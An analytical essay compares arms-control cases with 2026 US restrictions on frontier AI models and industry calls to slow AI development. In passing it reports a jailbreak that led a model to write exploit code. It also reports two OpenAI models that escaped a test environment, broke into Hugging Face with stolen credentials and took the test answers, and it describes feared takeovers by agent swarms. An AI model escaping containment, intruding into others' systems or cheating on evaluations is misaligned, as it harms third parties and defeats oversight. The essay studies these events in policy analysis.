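Industry has sometimes supported stronger inspections. In 1991 American and foreign trade associations proposed random inspections of every plant in the world capable of making chemical weapons or their ingredients. Western companies owned most of the plants already covered, so inspecting more plants would have extended the burden to their competitors as well as making cheating harder. The US government first favored the idea, then helped narrow it because inspectors might have gained access to sensitive military sites. Here the government's security interest limited verification more than the companies' commercial interest did.

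#### Penalties for staying out

The Chemical Weapons Convention requires members to restrict trade in certain chemicals with countries that don't join. The United States had insisted on these penalties, and by 1997 it risked facing them if it didn't ratify. Its chemical industry exported about $60 billion in chemicals a year. Fred Webber, the president of the Chemical Manufacturers Association, warned in a letter quoted in the Federation of American Scientists' *Business backs the CWC* that failure to ratify would put hundreds of millions of dollars in sales at risk. Clinton (1997) made the same argument in *Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States*.

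These penalties help explain why the industry campaigned so hard for the treaty at the end, but they can't explain its original support for a ban, which began about 15 years before the treaty was finished. In *U.S. Chemical Executive Backs Chemical Weapons Convention* (Remillard, 1997), an association executive said senators were still surprised to find the industry on the treaty's side.

#### What the opponents said

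Opponents suspected that large companies supported the treaty because it would hurt smaller competitors. Senator Jesse Helms, who chaired the Foreign Relations Committee, said the association represented only 191 companies, while the treaty would affect at least 3,000 businesses. He quoted former Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld's argument that large companies can handle regulations that keep smaller competitors out of a market. Webber replied that a third of his members had annual sales below $100 million, and the National Federation of Independent Business said it did not expect the treaty to affect its members.

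The Heritage Foundation's *The Chemical Weapons Convention* suggested that the chemical industry might be hoping for more sales to countries such as Iran. Webber called such accusations shameful, and the Commerce Department said it would keep its controls on exports to Iran and Libya. But the charge had some basis. The Office of Technology Assessment had expected the treaty to loosen some export controls eventually, and thought this would give the industry a strong incentive to support the treaty.

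The Senate approved the Chemical Weapons Convention by 74 votes to 26 on April 24, 1997, five days before it took effect. It is hard to tell how many votes the chemical industry changed. In *The Battle to Obtain U.S. Ratification of the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Krepon, Smithson and Parachini, 1997), Krepon credits the approaching deadline and President Clinton's late campaign, and says Senate Majority Leader Trent Lott's support was probably essential.

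Ratification also came with 28 conditions. One bars inspectors from taking samples out of the United States for analysis. Krepon thought China, Russia and Iran would probably copy it, which would make cheating harder to detect. He believed the condition might have been meant to protect business and security secrets. A government can join an agreement and still weaken the inspections it depends on, and companies that support the agreement may benefit from those weaker inspections.

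### The Soviet biological weapons program

The Soviet Union, which had no private arms companies, broke the Biological Weapons Convention. The treaty opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975. It bans developing, producing and stockpiling biological weapons, but it has no system of inspections. The Soviet Union formally administered the treaty along with the United States and Britain.

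At about the same time, Soviet leaders expanded their weapons program. In the early 1970s they set up Biopreparat, a network of institutes and factories that officially worked on vaccines and other civilian products. It secretly developed weapons from diseases such as anthrax, plague and smallpox. The wider program employed tens of thousands of people.

In April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military facility in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned much more about the Soviet biological weapons program in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the program in 1992 and ordered an end to it.

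Fear of the United States was one motive. Nixon had renounced biological weapons in 1969, but many people in the Soviet program did not believe him. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy head, later said he had assumed the Americans had a secret program too, until he toured former American weapons sites in December 1991 and found no sign of one. If others assumed the same, inspections in the 1970s might have removed one reason for the breach and made it riskier.

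No shareholder stood to gain from the program, but scientists and officials owed it their careers, budgets and privileges, much as officers of the American Chemical Warfare Service depended on their own service in the 1920s. The case therefore involves private interests as well as security, even though it lacks a profit motive.

The state also paid for the weapons itself. Soviet leaders evidently thought the military advantage was worth the expense, and without inspections they had little fear of being caught.

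### The four cases side by side

| Case | Profit motive | Security motive | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva Naval Conference, 1927 | Against limits: shipbuilders wanted orders | Divided: governments wanted limits, but disagreed over cruisers | No agreement until 1930 |
| Geneva Protocol, 1925 | Against the ban, though the weapons earned companies little | Mostly against: opponents wanted to be ready for gas warfare | United States stayed out until 1975 |
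| Chemical Weapons Convention, 1993 | For the ban: exports and reputation | Mostly for: the US had given up making the weapons | United States joined in 1997 |
| Soviet biological program after 1972 | None | Against the ban: fear of a secret American program | Secret breach for about two decades |

The table is consistent with the idea that limits fail when both motives oppose them and succeed when both support them, but it can't show how much either motive mattered, because the two changed together. Between 1926 and 1997, the chemical industry stopped making chemical weapons and the US government stopped wanting new ones. The two chemical agreements also differed in their inspections, their penalties and the time opponents had to organize. Four cases are too few to separate the effects of all these differences.

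The Soviet program shows that states can break arms agreements without companies pushing them to, and the Chemical Weapons Convention shows that an industry does not always oppose a treaty that regulates it. Neither case shows how often this happens.

The list is also skewed toward cases that became public. Historians know about Shearer's contract because he sued his employers, and about Biopreparat largely because insiders revealed it. A company that lobbied quietly, or a state that kept a small program secret, would not appear on the list.

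The largest gap in this evidence concerns enforcement. The worked example of two states under a training cap predicts that when the profit and security motives combine, a state will sign a limit and then let a profitable private supplier exceed it. None of the four cases shows this. The American cases are about whether to agree to a limit or join a treaty, and the Soviet breach took place inside the state rather than at a private supplier.

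### Where AI differs

Frontier developers resemble the chemical industry of the 1990s in that they earn far more from civilian customers than from armed forces. This gives them a similar reason to protect their reputations and their access to foreign markets. They are less like the shipbuilders of 1927, since a company that builds cruisers has few customers other than navies.

The Chemical Weapons Convention left nearly all of the industry's civilian business alone. A company could give up nerve agents and go on selling pesticides. Large civilian revenue made chemical companies willing to accept a ban, but it could make AI companies fight a cap on AI training, because a cap would restrict the civilian product itself. The convention is a better precedent for a ban on particular military uses of AI than for a cap on training.

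Civilian and military products would also be harder to tell apart in AI than in chemicals. Many chemicals have both kinds of use. Thiodiglycol, for example, is a solvent in ballpoint pen ink, but it can be turned into mustard agent in one step. Inspectors can still compare how much of a chemical a plant makes with how much its civilian products need. With AI, they could not tell from the amount of computation used to train a model whether a bank or an army will use the model.

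Trade penalties might also work differently for AI. American chemical companies worried about them because other countries could restrict trade in their products. Denying advanced chips to countries that reject an AI agreement would put less pressure on the United States, because American companies design most of those chips. Excluding American AI companies from foreign markets would be closer to what the chemical companies feared, but governments that use American models would have to give them up.

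## When have profit and security pulled in opposite directions?

Profit and security conflict whenever a foreign customer wants to buy American technology that could also help a rival's armed forces. This has happened repeatedly with AI chips since 2025, and it happened with AI models in 2026. In each case below, a company gave up revenue for a security reason, or its government tried to make it do so. These cases are evidence against treating profit and security as a single force, but the strength of that evidence depends on whether the security concern slowed the development of AI, delayed its release, or only changed who could buy it.

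### Chips for China

Nvidia designs most of the chips used to train frontier models, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, argues that selling them to China is good for American security as well as for Nvidia. He says that Chinese developers who can't buy from Nvidia will buy from Huawei, and that their money will help Huawei improve. He argues that selling to them would keep them writing software for Nvidia's platform and keep American technology the world's standard. He has also said that China's military would not rely on American chips, because the US government could cut off the supply.

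Anthropic argues that a shortage of chips is the main thing holding Chinese developers back. Whether Anthropic or Huang is right depends largely on how many chips Huawei can make. If Huawei could meet Chinese demand, Nvidia's sales would mostly replace Huawei's, but if it can't, as the projection Anthropic cites suggests, each Nvidia chip adds to China's total. Huang's argument is stronger over a decade, since a protected home market would give Huawei time and money to catch up.

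Each company's position suits its business, since Nvidia sells chips and Anthropic only buys them. Tight export controls also help Huawei, because its customers lose their best alternative.

The US government has taken both sides:

| Date | Decision | Effect on Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Requires a license to sell China the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier controls | Sales stop, and Nvidia takes a $4.5 billion charge |
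| July and August 2025 | Agrees to license the H20 in return for 15% of the revenue | Sales can resume, but Chinese authorities discourage purchases |
| December 2025 | Trump says he will allow sales of the H200, with 25% going to the government | Nvidia can offer a chip with more than six times the H20's processing power |
| January 2026 | Commerce Department agrees to consider H200 licenses case by case | Sales to China can't exceed half of the volume sold in the United States, and each shipment needs testing there first |

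Nvidia had a lot to lose in China. Sales there, including Hong Kong, brought in about $17 billion in the fiscal year that ended in January 2025, or 13% of its revenue, and Huang has estimated that the Chinese market could be worth $50 billion a year. But in February 2026 Nvidia told investors that its forecast for the next quarter assumed no sales of data-center computing chips to China. The US government had approved small amounts, but Nvidia didn't know whether the Chinese government would let them in. Chinese officials had their own worries about depending on American chips, which put them at odds with Chinese companies that wanted to buy them.

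The American policy was still loose in the summer of 2026. Christopher Padilla, who oversaw export controls at the Commerce Department under President George W. Bush, called it "permissive" and objected to the government taking a share of the money, according to CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable*. Enforcement had also slowed in one respect. S&P Global (2026) reported that by July, the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had not added a name to its export blacklist since the previous October, the longest gap since 2008. Meanwhile, the bureau was asking Congress to raise its enforcement budget from $122 million to $301 million.

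The dispute shows that profit and security can conflict, and that the government may settle the conflict in favor of profit. The revenue share gave the government its own financial interest, since $10 billion in H200 sales would bring it about $2.5 billion. None of these decisions limited what American developers could build. When chips are scarce, a ban on sales to China may even leave more chips for those developers.

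### The customers Anthropic turned away

Anthropic already refused to sell its models inside China, but Chinese companies could still buy access through subsidiaries in other countries. In September 2025 it closed this gap by barring any company, wherever it operates, that is more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies based in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer its services. Anthropic argued that Chinese law could force such customers to share data or cooperate with the intelligence services. It also feared that they would use Claude to help China's military or to train competing models.

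An Anthropic executive told the Financial Times at the time that the rule would cost the company low hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue. In his February 2026 statement on the Pentagon dispute, Amodei put the amount at "several hundred million dollars." Both figures come from the company, and Amodei used his to show that Anthropic took national security seriously. If they are roughly right, Anthropic gave up a significant share of its revenue. Its annualized revenue was a little over $5 billion in August 2025, so a loss of $300 million would have been about 6%.

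The ban also had some commercial value because it made it harder for Chinese competitors to copy Claude by collecting its answers. That value is hard to estimate, but a company interested only in the next year's revenue would probably have kept the customers and watched their accounts more closely.

In this case a company acted on a security concern before its government required it to, though the government may yet make such rules compulsory. According to *The China Clause* (Zhou, 2026), Anthropic warns in its share prospectus that future laws or orders could stop it from serving customers linked to China. It also warns that tighter regulation in the West could let competitors elsewhere develop AI faster. Companies have to list such risks for investors, so these warnings are weak evidence of how likely Anthropic thinks the risks are.

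The ban on Chinese-owned companies redirected sales but did not slow development. A company that lost access to Claude could use a Chinese model instead, and Anthropic could sell the same computing capacity to someone else.

### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic gave up more potential customers in April 2026, when it decided not to release Claude Mythos Preview to the public because it considered the model too good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Instead, it offered access to selected organizations through Project Glasswing, a program for finding and fixing flaws in important software before attackers could use them.

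The restriction delayed the release of this kind of model by about two months. On June 9, Anthropic launched two versions of a newer model. Claude Fable 5 was available to everyone and had strong safeguards, while Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a few Glasswing partners. Anthropic deliberately set Fable 5's classifiers to block many harmless requests as well as dangerous ones, and began keeping customers' data for 30 days to investigate misuse. Some customers disliked both measures.

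There is little sign that any of this slowed Anthropic's development of new models, since the company had a successor ready within two months. But it did move staff from other teams in the month before the launch to double the number of people working on safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

Caution could also be good for business. Calling a model too dangerous to sell advertises its capabilities, and the selected organizations were valuable customers. But commercial motives explain the announcement better than they explain the months of lost sales.

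At first Anthropic chose who got access. The government became more involved over the spring, as the company worked with several departments on the executive order that Trump signed on June 2. The order invited developers to let the government examine their most capable models for up to 30 days before release, and to work with officials on choosing "trusted partners" for early access. Participation was voluntary, and the order ruled out any mandatory license for releasing a model, but ten days later the Commerce Department imposed a license requirement on Anthropic.

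### The government stops Fable 5 and Mythos 5

At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The letter required the company to get a license before any foreign national, including its own employees, could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5 inside or outside the United States. Gizmodo reported that Anthropic had less than 90 minutes to comply. Since Anthropic couldn't reliably tell which of its users were foreign, it shut off both models for everyone. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), called this the first known use of American export controls against a particular frontier model.

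#### What was the danger?

Lutnick did not explain the danger in the letter. Anthropic understood that officials were worried about a jailbreak, a way of phrasing requests that gets around a model's safeguards. Researchers at Amazon had found one that led Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them.

David Sacks, who had been the White House's AI adviser, gave the fullest public defense of the order. He said the jailbreak made a "cyber weapon" usable and that Anthropic had refused a request to fix the problem or withdraw the model (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). Anthropic replied that the vulnerabilities were minor and that other public models could find them. In Anthropic's testing, several older models, including its own small and cheap Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same code as Fable 5.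 CyberScoop also described the capabilities in Amazon's report as nothing new.

The public evidence favors Anthropic in this argument about the particular jailbreak. But officials could reasonably have feared a better jailbreak, since Anthropic itself had warned that someone would probably find one eventually. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told Congress in July that the government based the order on its own evaluation of the risks of spreading the model, not on a phone call. He would not confirm or deny a report that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had raised the matter with the White House.

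A simple profit motive doesn't explain Amazon's part in the affair. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and rents computing power to the company, so it stood to lose money from a report that led to Anthropic's best product being taken off the market.

#### Was it legal?

The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which lets it privately tell a single company that it needs a license, without making a public rule. The department had used such letters before to block sales of advanced chips to China. Kessler said the letters don't require sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments, as ordinary license decisions do, and that no such review took place.

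Lutnick cited two legal provisions. One allows temporary controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. The other covers military-intelligence uses by a defined group of countries, including China and Russia, yet the order applied to nearly every foreigner in the world. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds the second provision an odd fit for the order and questions whether the department had the power to issue it.

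Export rules cover the "release" of technology to a foreigner, even in the United States. But someone who asks Fable 5 a question sees its answer, not its weights or code, and the department has traditionally treated such cloud computing as a service outside these rules. It could argue that access amounts to release because foreign developers can copy a model by collecting its answers. However, the rules don't treat giving a foreigner in the United States a finished program as an export, even though a skilled engineer could work out the original code from it.

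Rozenshtein, a law professor, was more sympathetic. He thought export law could plausibly support the order, because some of the model's answers might count as controlled technology if they helped someone build tools for cyberattacks. But he doubted that this would justify cutting off all foreign access. He noted that the House had passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many lawmakers thought existing law did not adequately cover it. At least one company sued on June 23, but Commerce lifted the order a week later.

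#### The conditions for return

On June 26 the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. It lifted the remaining controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day, 19 days after the order.

Lutnick wrote that he had lifted the restrictions because Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks and fix them, to cooperate with the government on protocols for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reported that he kept the option of reimposing them. Anthropic also trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, but also blocks harmless coding requests more often. For future models that advance capabilities relevant to national security, it promised the government early access, staff to help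 with testing, and a "significant compute allocation" for testing and research.

#### What it cost

Anthropic's lost sales are hard to estimate because Fable 5 had been on the market for only three days and many customers could switch to the company's older models. The greater risk was to its plans to go public. Investors had valued it at $965 billion in May, and they now knew that the government could switch off its leading product on a Friday evening. FutureSearch, which publishes forecasts, lowered its estimated chance of Anthropic going public before late May 2027 from about 88% to about 78%.

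Anthropic's share sale had reached the stage of a public prospectus by early October. In the prospectus, the company warned that its views on AI safety could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action," according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety*.

The order may also hurt other American companies. European lawmakers called it a "kill switch" and cited it as a reason for Europe to develop its own AI. David Linthicum, a cloud-computing analyst, told Fortune (2026) that foreign customers might switch to suppliers in their own countries and that OpenAI might hesitate to release its next model.

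The order was also hard to reconcile with the government's policy on chips. Dean Ball, who had briefly worked on AI policy in the Trump administration, called it "cartoonish" that officials who favored selling advanced chips to China would bar Britain from America's best models, Fortune (2026) reported. A state's security motive depends on which officials make a decision and what worries them at the time.

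### OpenAI gets a request

Two weeks after the order against Anthropic, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only about 20 companies, at the government's request. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI gave officials the names of customers and the officials gave feedback on them. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that the company had expected to stagger the release, but not to need approval for each customer.

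The concern was again hacking, along with biology. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) described the strongest version as competitive with Mythos Preview on one test of exploiting software flaws, while using about a third as much output. It also said the model had found bugs in the Chrome and Firefox browsers but had not turned them into a complete attack by itself. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the model, and OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer questions. The public got access on July 9, after 13 days.

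The legal basis was even weaker than in Anthropic's case, because there was no order. When Axios reported that OpenAI had received approval, a White House official replied that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when to release their models. This was formally correct, but OpenAI had just watched Anthropic lose its two newest products. A week later, Kessler told Congress that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the voluntary process.

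OpenAI cooperated, but said this kind of process should not become "the long-term default" because it kept the best tools from users, including people who defend computer systems. That objection fits its commercial interest. Sam Altman also gave a commercial reason for accepting checks. He told CNBC that a company that wants to sell powerful models widely needs people to trust its safety claims.

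### Did security concerns slow development?

The five cases affected different stages of a model's life:

| Case | Who acted on the security concern | Development | Release | Sales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip controls | US government, which later loosened them | Not slowed in the US, perhaps slowed in China | Not affected | Redirected from China |
| Bar on Chinese-controlled customers | Anthropic | Not slowed | Not affected | Redirected to other customers |
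| Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic | No clear effect | About two months until a similar model was public | Limited to selected organizations |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | US government, by order | Perhaps slowed slightly | Fable 5 withdrawn for 19 days, Mythos 5 restricted for longer | Lost or moved to older models |
| GPT-5.6 | US government, by request | No clear effect | Public release delayed by 13 days | Delayed |

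The June order had the best chance of slowing development, because it covered Anthropic's foreign employees. Developers use their newest models to help build the next ones, and many of their researchers are not American. Rozenshtein warned that a lasting control on model weights would make it very difficult for American companies to keep the foreign talent they need. But the order lasted less than three weeks, too short a time to show such an effect.

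Safety testing also takes computing power that could otherwise go into training. OpenAI used more than 700,000 hours of chip time on automated attempts to break GPT-5.6's safeguards. That equals running about 1,000 of Nvidia's older A100 chips for a month, a small amount for a company of OpenAI's size.

#### A state may want the model for itself

A government can keep a model from the public and still want it built, which is the strongest reason not to make too much of these cases. Sobhan reports that on the day the controls ended, CIA Director John Ratcliffe compared the most advanced models' capabilities to nuclear weapons. States with nuclear weapons try hard to stop others from getting them, and few have given up their own.

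The government's conduct in June fits this objection well. Its order restricted foreigners' access to the models but left American agencies free to use them if Anthropic could supply those agencies separately. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reported that federal agencies were among the first to regain Mythos 5 when the government relaxed the order. The public waited several more days for the more restricted Fable 5. On July 9, Quartz (2026) reported that only a narrow set of American organizations could use Mythos 5, although the export controls had formally ended. Anthropic was still working with the government to extend access to its other partners, including those abroad.

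The conflict in these events was over who could use the models. Nothing suggests that officials wanted Anthropic or OpenAI to stop training better ones. An order to halt a training run, or a decision to keep a dangerous model from the government's own agencies, would have suggested this. Under an international cap on training, the company and the state could therefore still both want to build a better model.

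Lasting limits on release could still weaken the combined motive. If the government regularly restricted the best models to 100 approved customers, investors would expect to earn less, and the state would eventually have to pay more of the cost itself. Delays of two or three weeks are far too short to have this effect.

The June order is also evidence that a government can be willing to punish its own AI companies. It shut down a leading developer's best product with less than 90 minutes' notice and somewhat damaged America's reputation as a supplier. But Anthropic was an unusual target, because the Pentagon had already blacklisted it, and Hegseth publicly celebrated the new order. OpenAI, which had an agreement for the Pentagon's classified networks, received a request rather than an order. That would fit with governments going easier on their suppliers, but it may also be because OpenAI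 had shown officials its model in advance and had not yet released it, so there was nothing to withdraw.

The government may soon have another reason to be lenient with OpenAI. In July, Altman confirmed that the company and the Trump administration were discussing a government equity stake. If they agree on one, officials who ask OpenAI to delay a model will reduce the value of the government's own shares.

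## What happened when AI companies asked for a slowdown in 2026?

The June restrictions on Anthropic's and OpenAI's models limited who could use them. In July, employees of both companies raised the separate problem of how fast anyone should build the next models. By mid-September, the heads of four frontier developers supported a coordinated slowdown, and President Trump had rejected the idea because he wanted to stay ahead of China.

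### The July statement

On July 28, employees of several frontier developers published a short statement, "Pacing the Frontier." They wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools. Their main worry was recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems take over much of the work of designing their successors, perhaps faster than people can follow. According to Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, the signatories wanted the world to be able to slow down later but did not ask any company to do so yet.

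The list had 1,134 signatures on the first day, nearly a quarter of them anonymous, according to a copy saved by a GitHub user, akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). Le360's *More than 1,200 AI workers urge US government to "deliberately pace" development* (2026) reported 1,273 by July 30, and the total kept rising. The signers included Amodei, several of his cofounders, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, and Anca Dragan, who leads safety and alignment work at Google DeepMind. They signed as employees, so the statement did not commit their companies to anything.

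Shortly before, a security breach had alarmed many people in the industry. OpenAI disclosed that two of its models, one of them unreleased, had broken out of a closed test environment and reached the internet through a previously unknown software flaw. They then used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and obtained the answers to the cybersecurity test they were taking. Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion days before OpenAI linked the incident to its own testing.

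The signatories turned to the government because they thought no developer could slow down alone without falling behind. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares this to the prisoner's dilemma in game theory. Each company might prefer that all of them slow down rather than none. But whatever the others choose, a company gains customers by going faster, so all of them go fast. A neutral body that checked every company's pace could change this.

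Altman told reporters on July 29 that he had talked to White House officials about the need for pacing, and that OpenAI had helped shape the statement's wording. Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, endorsed the statement a week later in *Gottheimer Supports "Pacing the Frontier" Petition* (2026) and called for mandatory rules.

Nolan calls the wording careful and slightly vague. The vagueness probably helped rivals agree on it, but it also let people sign without settling how much to slow down or who would decide. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, told Nolan that the signatories he had spoken to didn't want a pause.

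### Amodei's case for pacing

The pressure grew in early September. OpenAI released a new flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, on September 3. According to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), Pachocki wrote within days that no lab had solved alignment (getting AI systems to do what their developers intend) or monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, then resigned and published a warning about AI growing out of control, which was widely shared online.

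One of the two reasons Amodei (2026) gave for slowing down, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* on September 12, was that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. He wrote that, left unchecked, this could outrun people's ability to understand and control the systems.

The other was the Hugging Face breach. He described the models as a swarm of agents that attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack and sacrificed themselves for the group's success. The damage was minimal, but he feared that within 6 to 12 months a similarly misaligned but more capable swarm could take over a large share of the internet's computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He said less severe incidents had occurred at other companies, including his own.

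This was a large change from January, when he called substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable." In the September essay, he argued that the pause proposed in a 2023 open letter would have achieved little because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. He compared studying those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models deceive, cheat and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers can now study these problems directly. He thought an extra year or two before models reached critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk.

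By pacing, Amodei did not mean halting training. Companies would take enough time to align and safeguard each model, and outsiders would confirm that they had. He proposed three steps, which did not have to happen strictly in order:

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier developer gives an outside team, such as the research group METR, the kind of access its own employees have. The evaluators check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine how it trains models as well as the finished products. Bank supervisors who work inside the banks they oversee are the precedent.
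2. **Coordination among democracies.** Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of "unchecked AI progress." Amodei warned that some forms of this would be legally difficult without government support, probably because competition law restricts agreements between rivals to hold back their products.
3. **Global coordination.** The United States and other democracies try to reach agreements with authoritarian governments, as far as that is possible, while taking the difficulty of verification seriously.

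Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators without waiting for anyone else, and asked governments to require them at other companies. Evaluators make it easier to check whether a company is keeping a promise to slow down, but they don't slow development themselves. The other two steps do limit speed, but they require competitors and governments to agree.

### What if China does not join?

Coordination among democracies could go ahead without China, but Amodei did not want the United States to lose its lead as a result. He wrote that pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI." In his November follow-up essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejected stopping or pausing AI as infeasible and undesirable, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first." He also wanted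 to keep export controls while the United States sought China's cooperation.

A simple calculation shows how tight these conditions are. Suppose American developers are six months ahead and slow to half speed while Chinese developers continue at the old American speed. China catches up after 12 months. In that time, American developers make the progress they would otherwise have made in six months, so they gain six months for safety work. If they slowed down more, China would catch up sooner, but they would still gain six months. Unless China also slows down, American developers therefore can't delay by more than their lead without falling behind.

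In May 2026, Anthropic said the American lead was "at least several months", which is probably less than the year or two Amodei hoped for. On these assumptions, he would need either Chinese participation or a larger lead, which he seeks through tighter export controls.

The calculation may be too pessimistic because it treats Chinese progress as independent of American progress. Anthropic says Chinese developers keep up partly by copying the answers of American models. If that is right, slowing the American frontier would also slow China, and democracies could gain more time than their current lead gives them. Amodei's complaint about copying is therefore also one of the better arguments that the United States could safely slow down first.

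### Who agreed with him?

*Trump Sees Race Against China as Key Issue on AI Regulation* (Romoser, McGraw and Ramkumar, 2026) reports that Altman, Elon Musk of SpaceX (which owns xAI) and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all said on the day the essay was published that they supported a coordinated slowdown. None of them offered to slow down while the others continued.

Jensen Huang of Nvidia was not among the supporters they listed. Later that month, he sat beside Trump at the White House and said that trust and innovation "are not in conflict" and that safety is how companies earn trust. On that view, safety work helps companies sell AI and gives them little reason to build it more slowly. The view also suits Nvidia's business, since slower training could mean fewer chip orders.

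Several critics objected to who was asking for the slowdown. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed with Amodei that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom, but noted that Anthropic was winning that race and preparing to sell shares. Karpf mainly asked whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself at all.

In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) accepted that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but thought Amodei had asserted the danger of a Chinese lead without demonstrating it. Bauschard asked which capabilities China would lead in, how large the lead would have to be, and how a slightly better model would turn into military domination. If AI did become powerful enough to matter more than factories, energy and alliances, there would be little reason to assume that the United States could control it either.

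Amodei's language about China may also make an agreement harder to reach. In a letter in The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation* (2026), a freelance policy adviser argued that China was unlikely to negotiate after Amodei called it "authoritarian" and a "grave danger." The adviser cited a study which found that negative descriptions of an adversary make the public less willing to cooperate with it against a common threat, but acknowledged that the study was about the public, not the leaders who would decide. Xi's government set up an AI dialogue with Washington two weeks after Amodei's essay, so the language didn't prevent talks, though it may have made them less ambitious.

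### Trump says no

Trump responded on September 13, during a trip to Ireland. He said "we can put guardrails," but blamed the warnings on unnamed "negative forces" who were "bringing up things that won't happen." Asked whether the industry should slow down, he said the United States was ahead of China and he wanted to stay ahead, because "whoever wins AI wins" (Superville and Tang, 2026, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*).

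His AI adviser, David Sacks, defended minimal regulation the same weekend. Sacks and others in Silicon Valley also said that Coxon had coordinated with nonprofit groups that favor government controls. Coxon has said he acted on his own.

The summit with Xi later that month did not change Trump's mind. On September 26, the day after it ended, he told reporters that the United States "is not going to be putting on brakes." He compared the fear of AI to other "hoaxes," which for him include climate change, and said the people behind it wanted to stop American progress. He also did not want to combine efforts with China, saying, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other" (*Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts*, 2026).

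Three days later, Trump added a commercial reason, saying that working with Xi to govern AI would hurt American AI companies, according to KSL's *Trump says working with Xi on AI would hurt US companies*. He had now rejected international coordination both because the country was ahead and because its companies would suffer. Together, his statements are the clearest public example of a head of government combining the two motives. They are also some evidence against the idea that companies dictate the policy, because the heads of four of the leading developers had just asked for a slowdown.

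Trump instead offered the companies self-regulation through a voluntary White House accord, which six of them signed that same day, September 29. He called it "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution. Basu reported that the one-page text includes outside evaluators among its controls and refers vaguely to future laws or regulations. Amodei signed but told reporters it was only "a start." Sacks wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. The accord included something close to the embedded evaluators Amodei had proposed, but not his limits on speed.

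Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, described Congress as divided and inactive on AI, and thought major safety legislation or global cooperation was unlikely before a serious incident.

### What the United States and China agreed

American and Chinese officials had discussed AI during trade consultations before the September summit. The summit produced an AI dialogue and an incident channel, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent concentrated on the channel, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The two governments also agreed to speed up separate work on communications in a military crisis, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

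The two governments' accounts differed slightly on the technology's name. The White House said both sides had agreed to call it "super intelligence," but the Chinese government's announcement called it AI, as did Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026).

A warning channel could help in an incident like the Hugging Face breach. If an escaped American model attacked a Chinese bank, Beijing might think the attack was deliberate unless Washington explained quickly. But by mid-November the governments had not said publicly which incidents would require a warning, who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

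Bessent described a somewhat wider agenda on November 10. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that he expected the two sides to share good practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping people in control of the technology. He also said that neither country should have illusions about their differences, and that they would keep competing. Sharing test methods would fit easily with that competition, since a country can learn to test its models better without building them more slowly.

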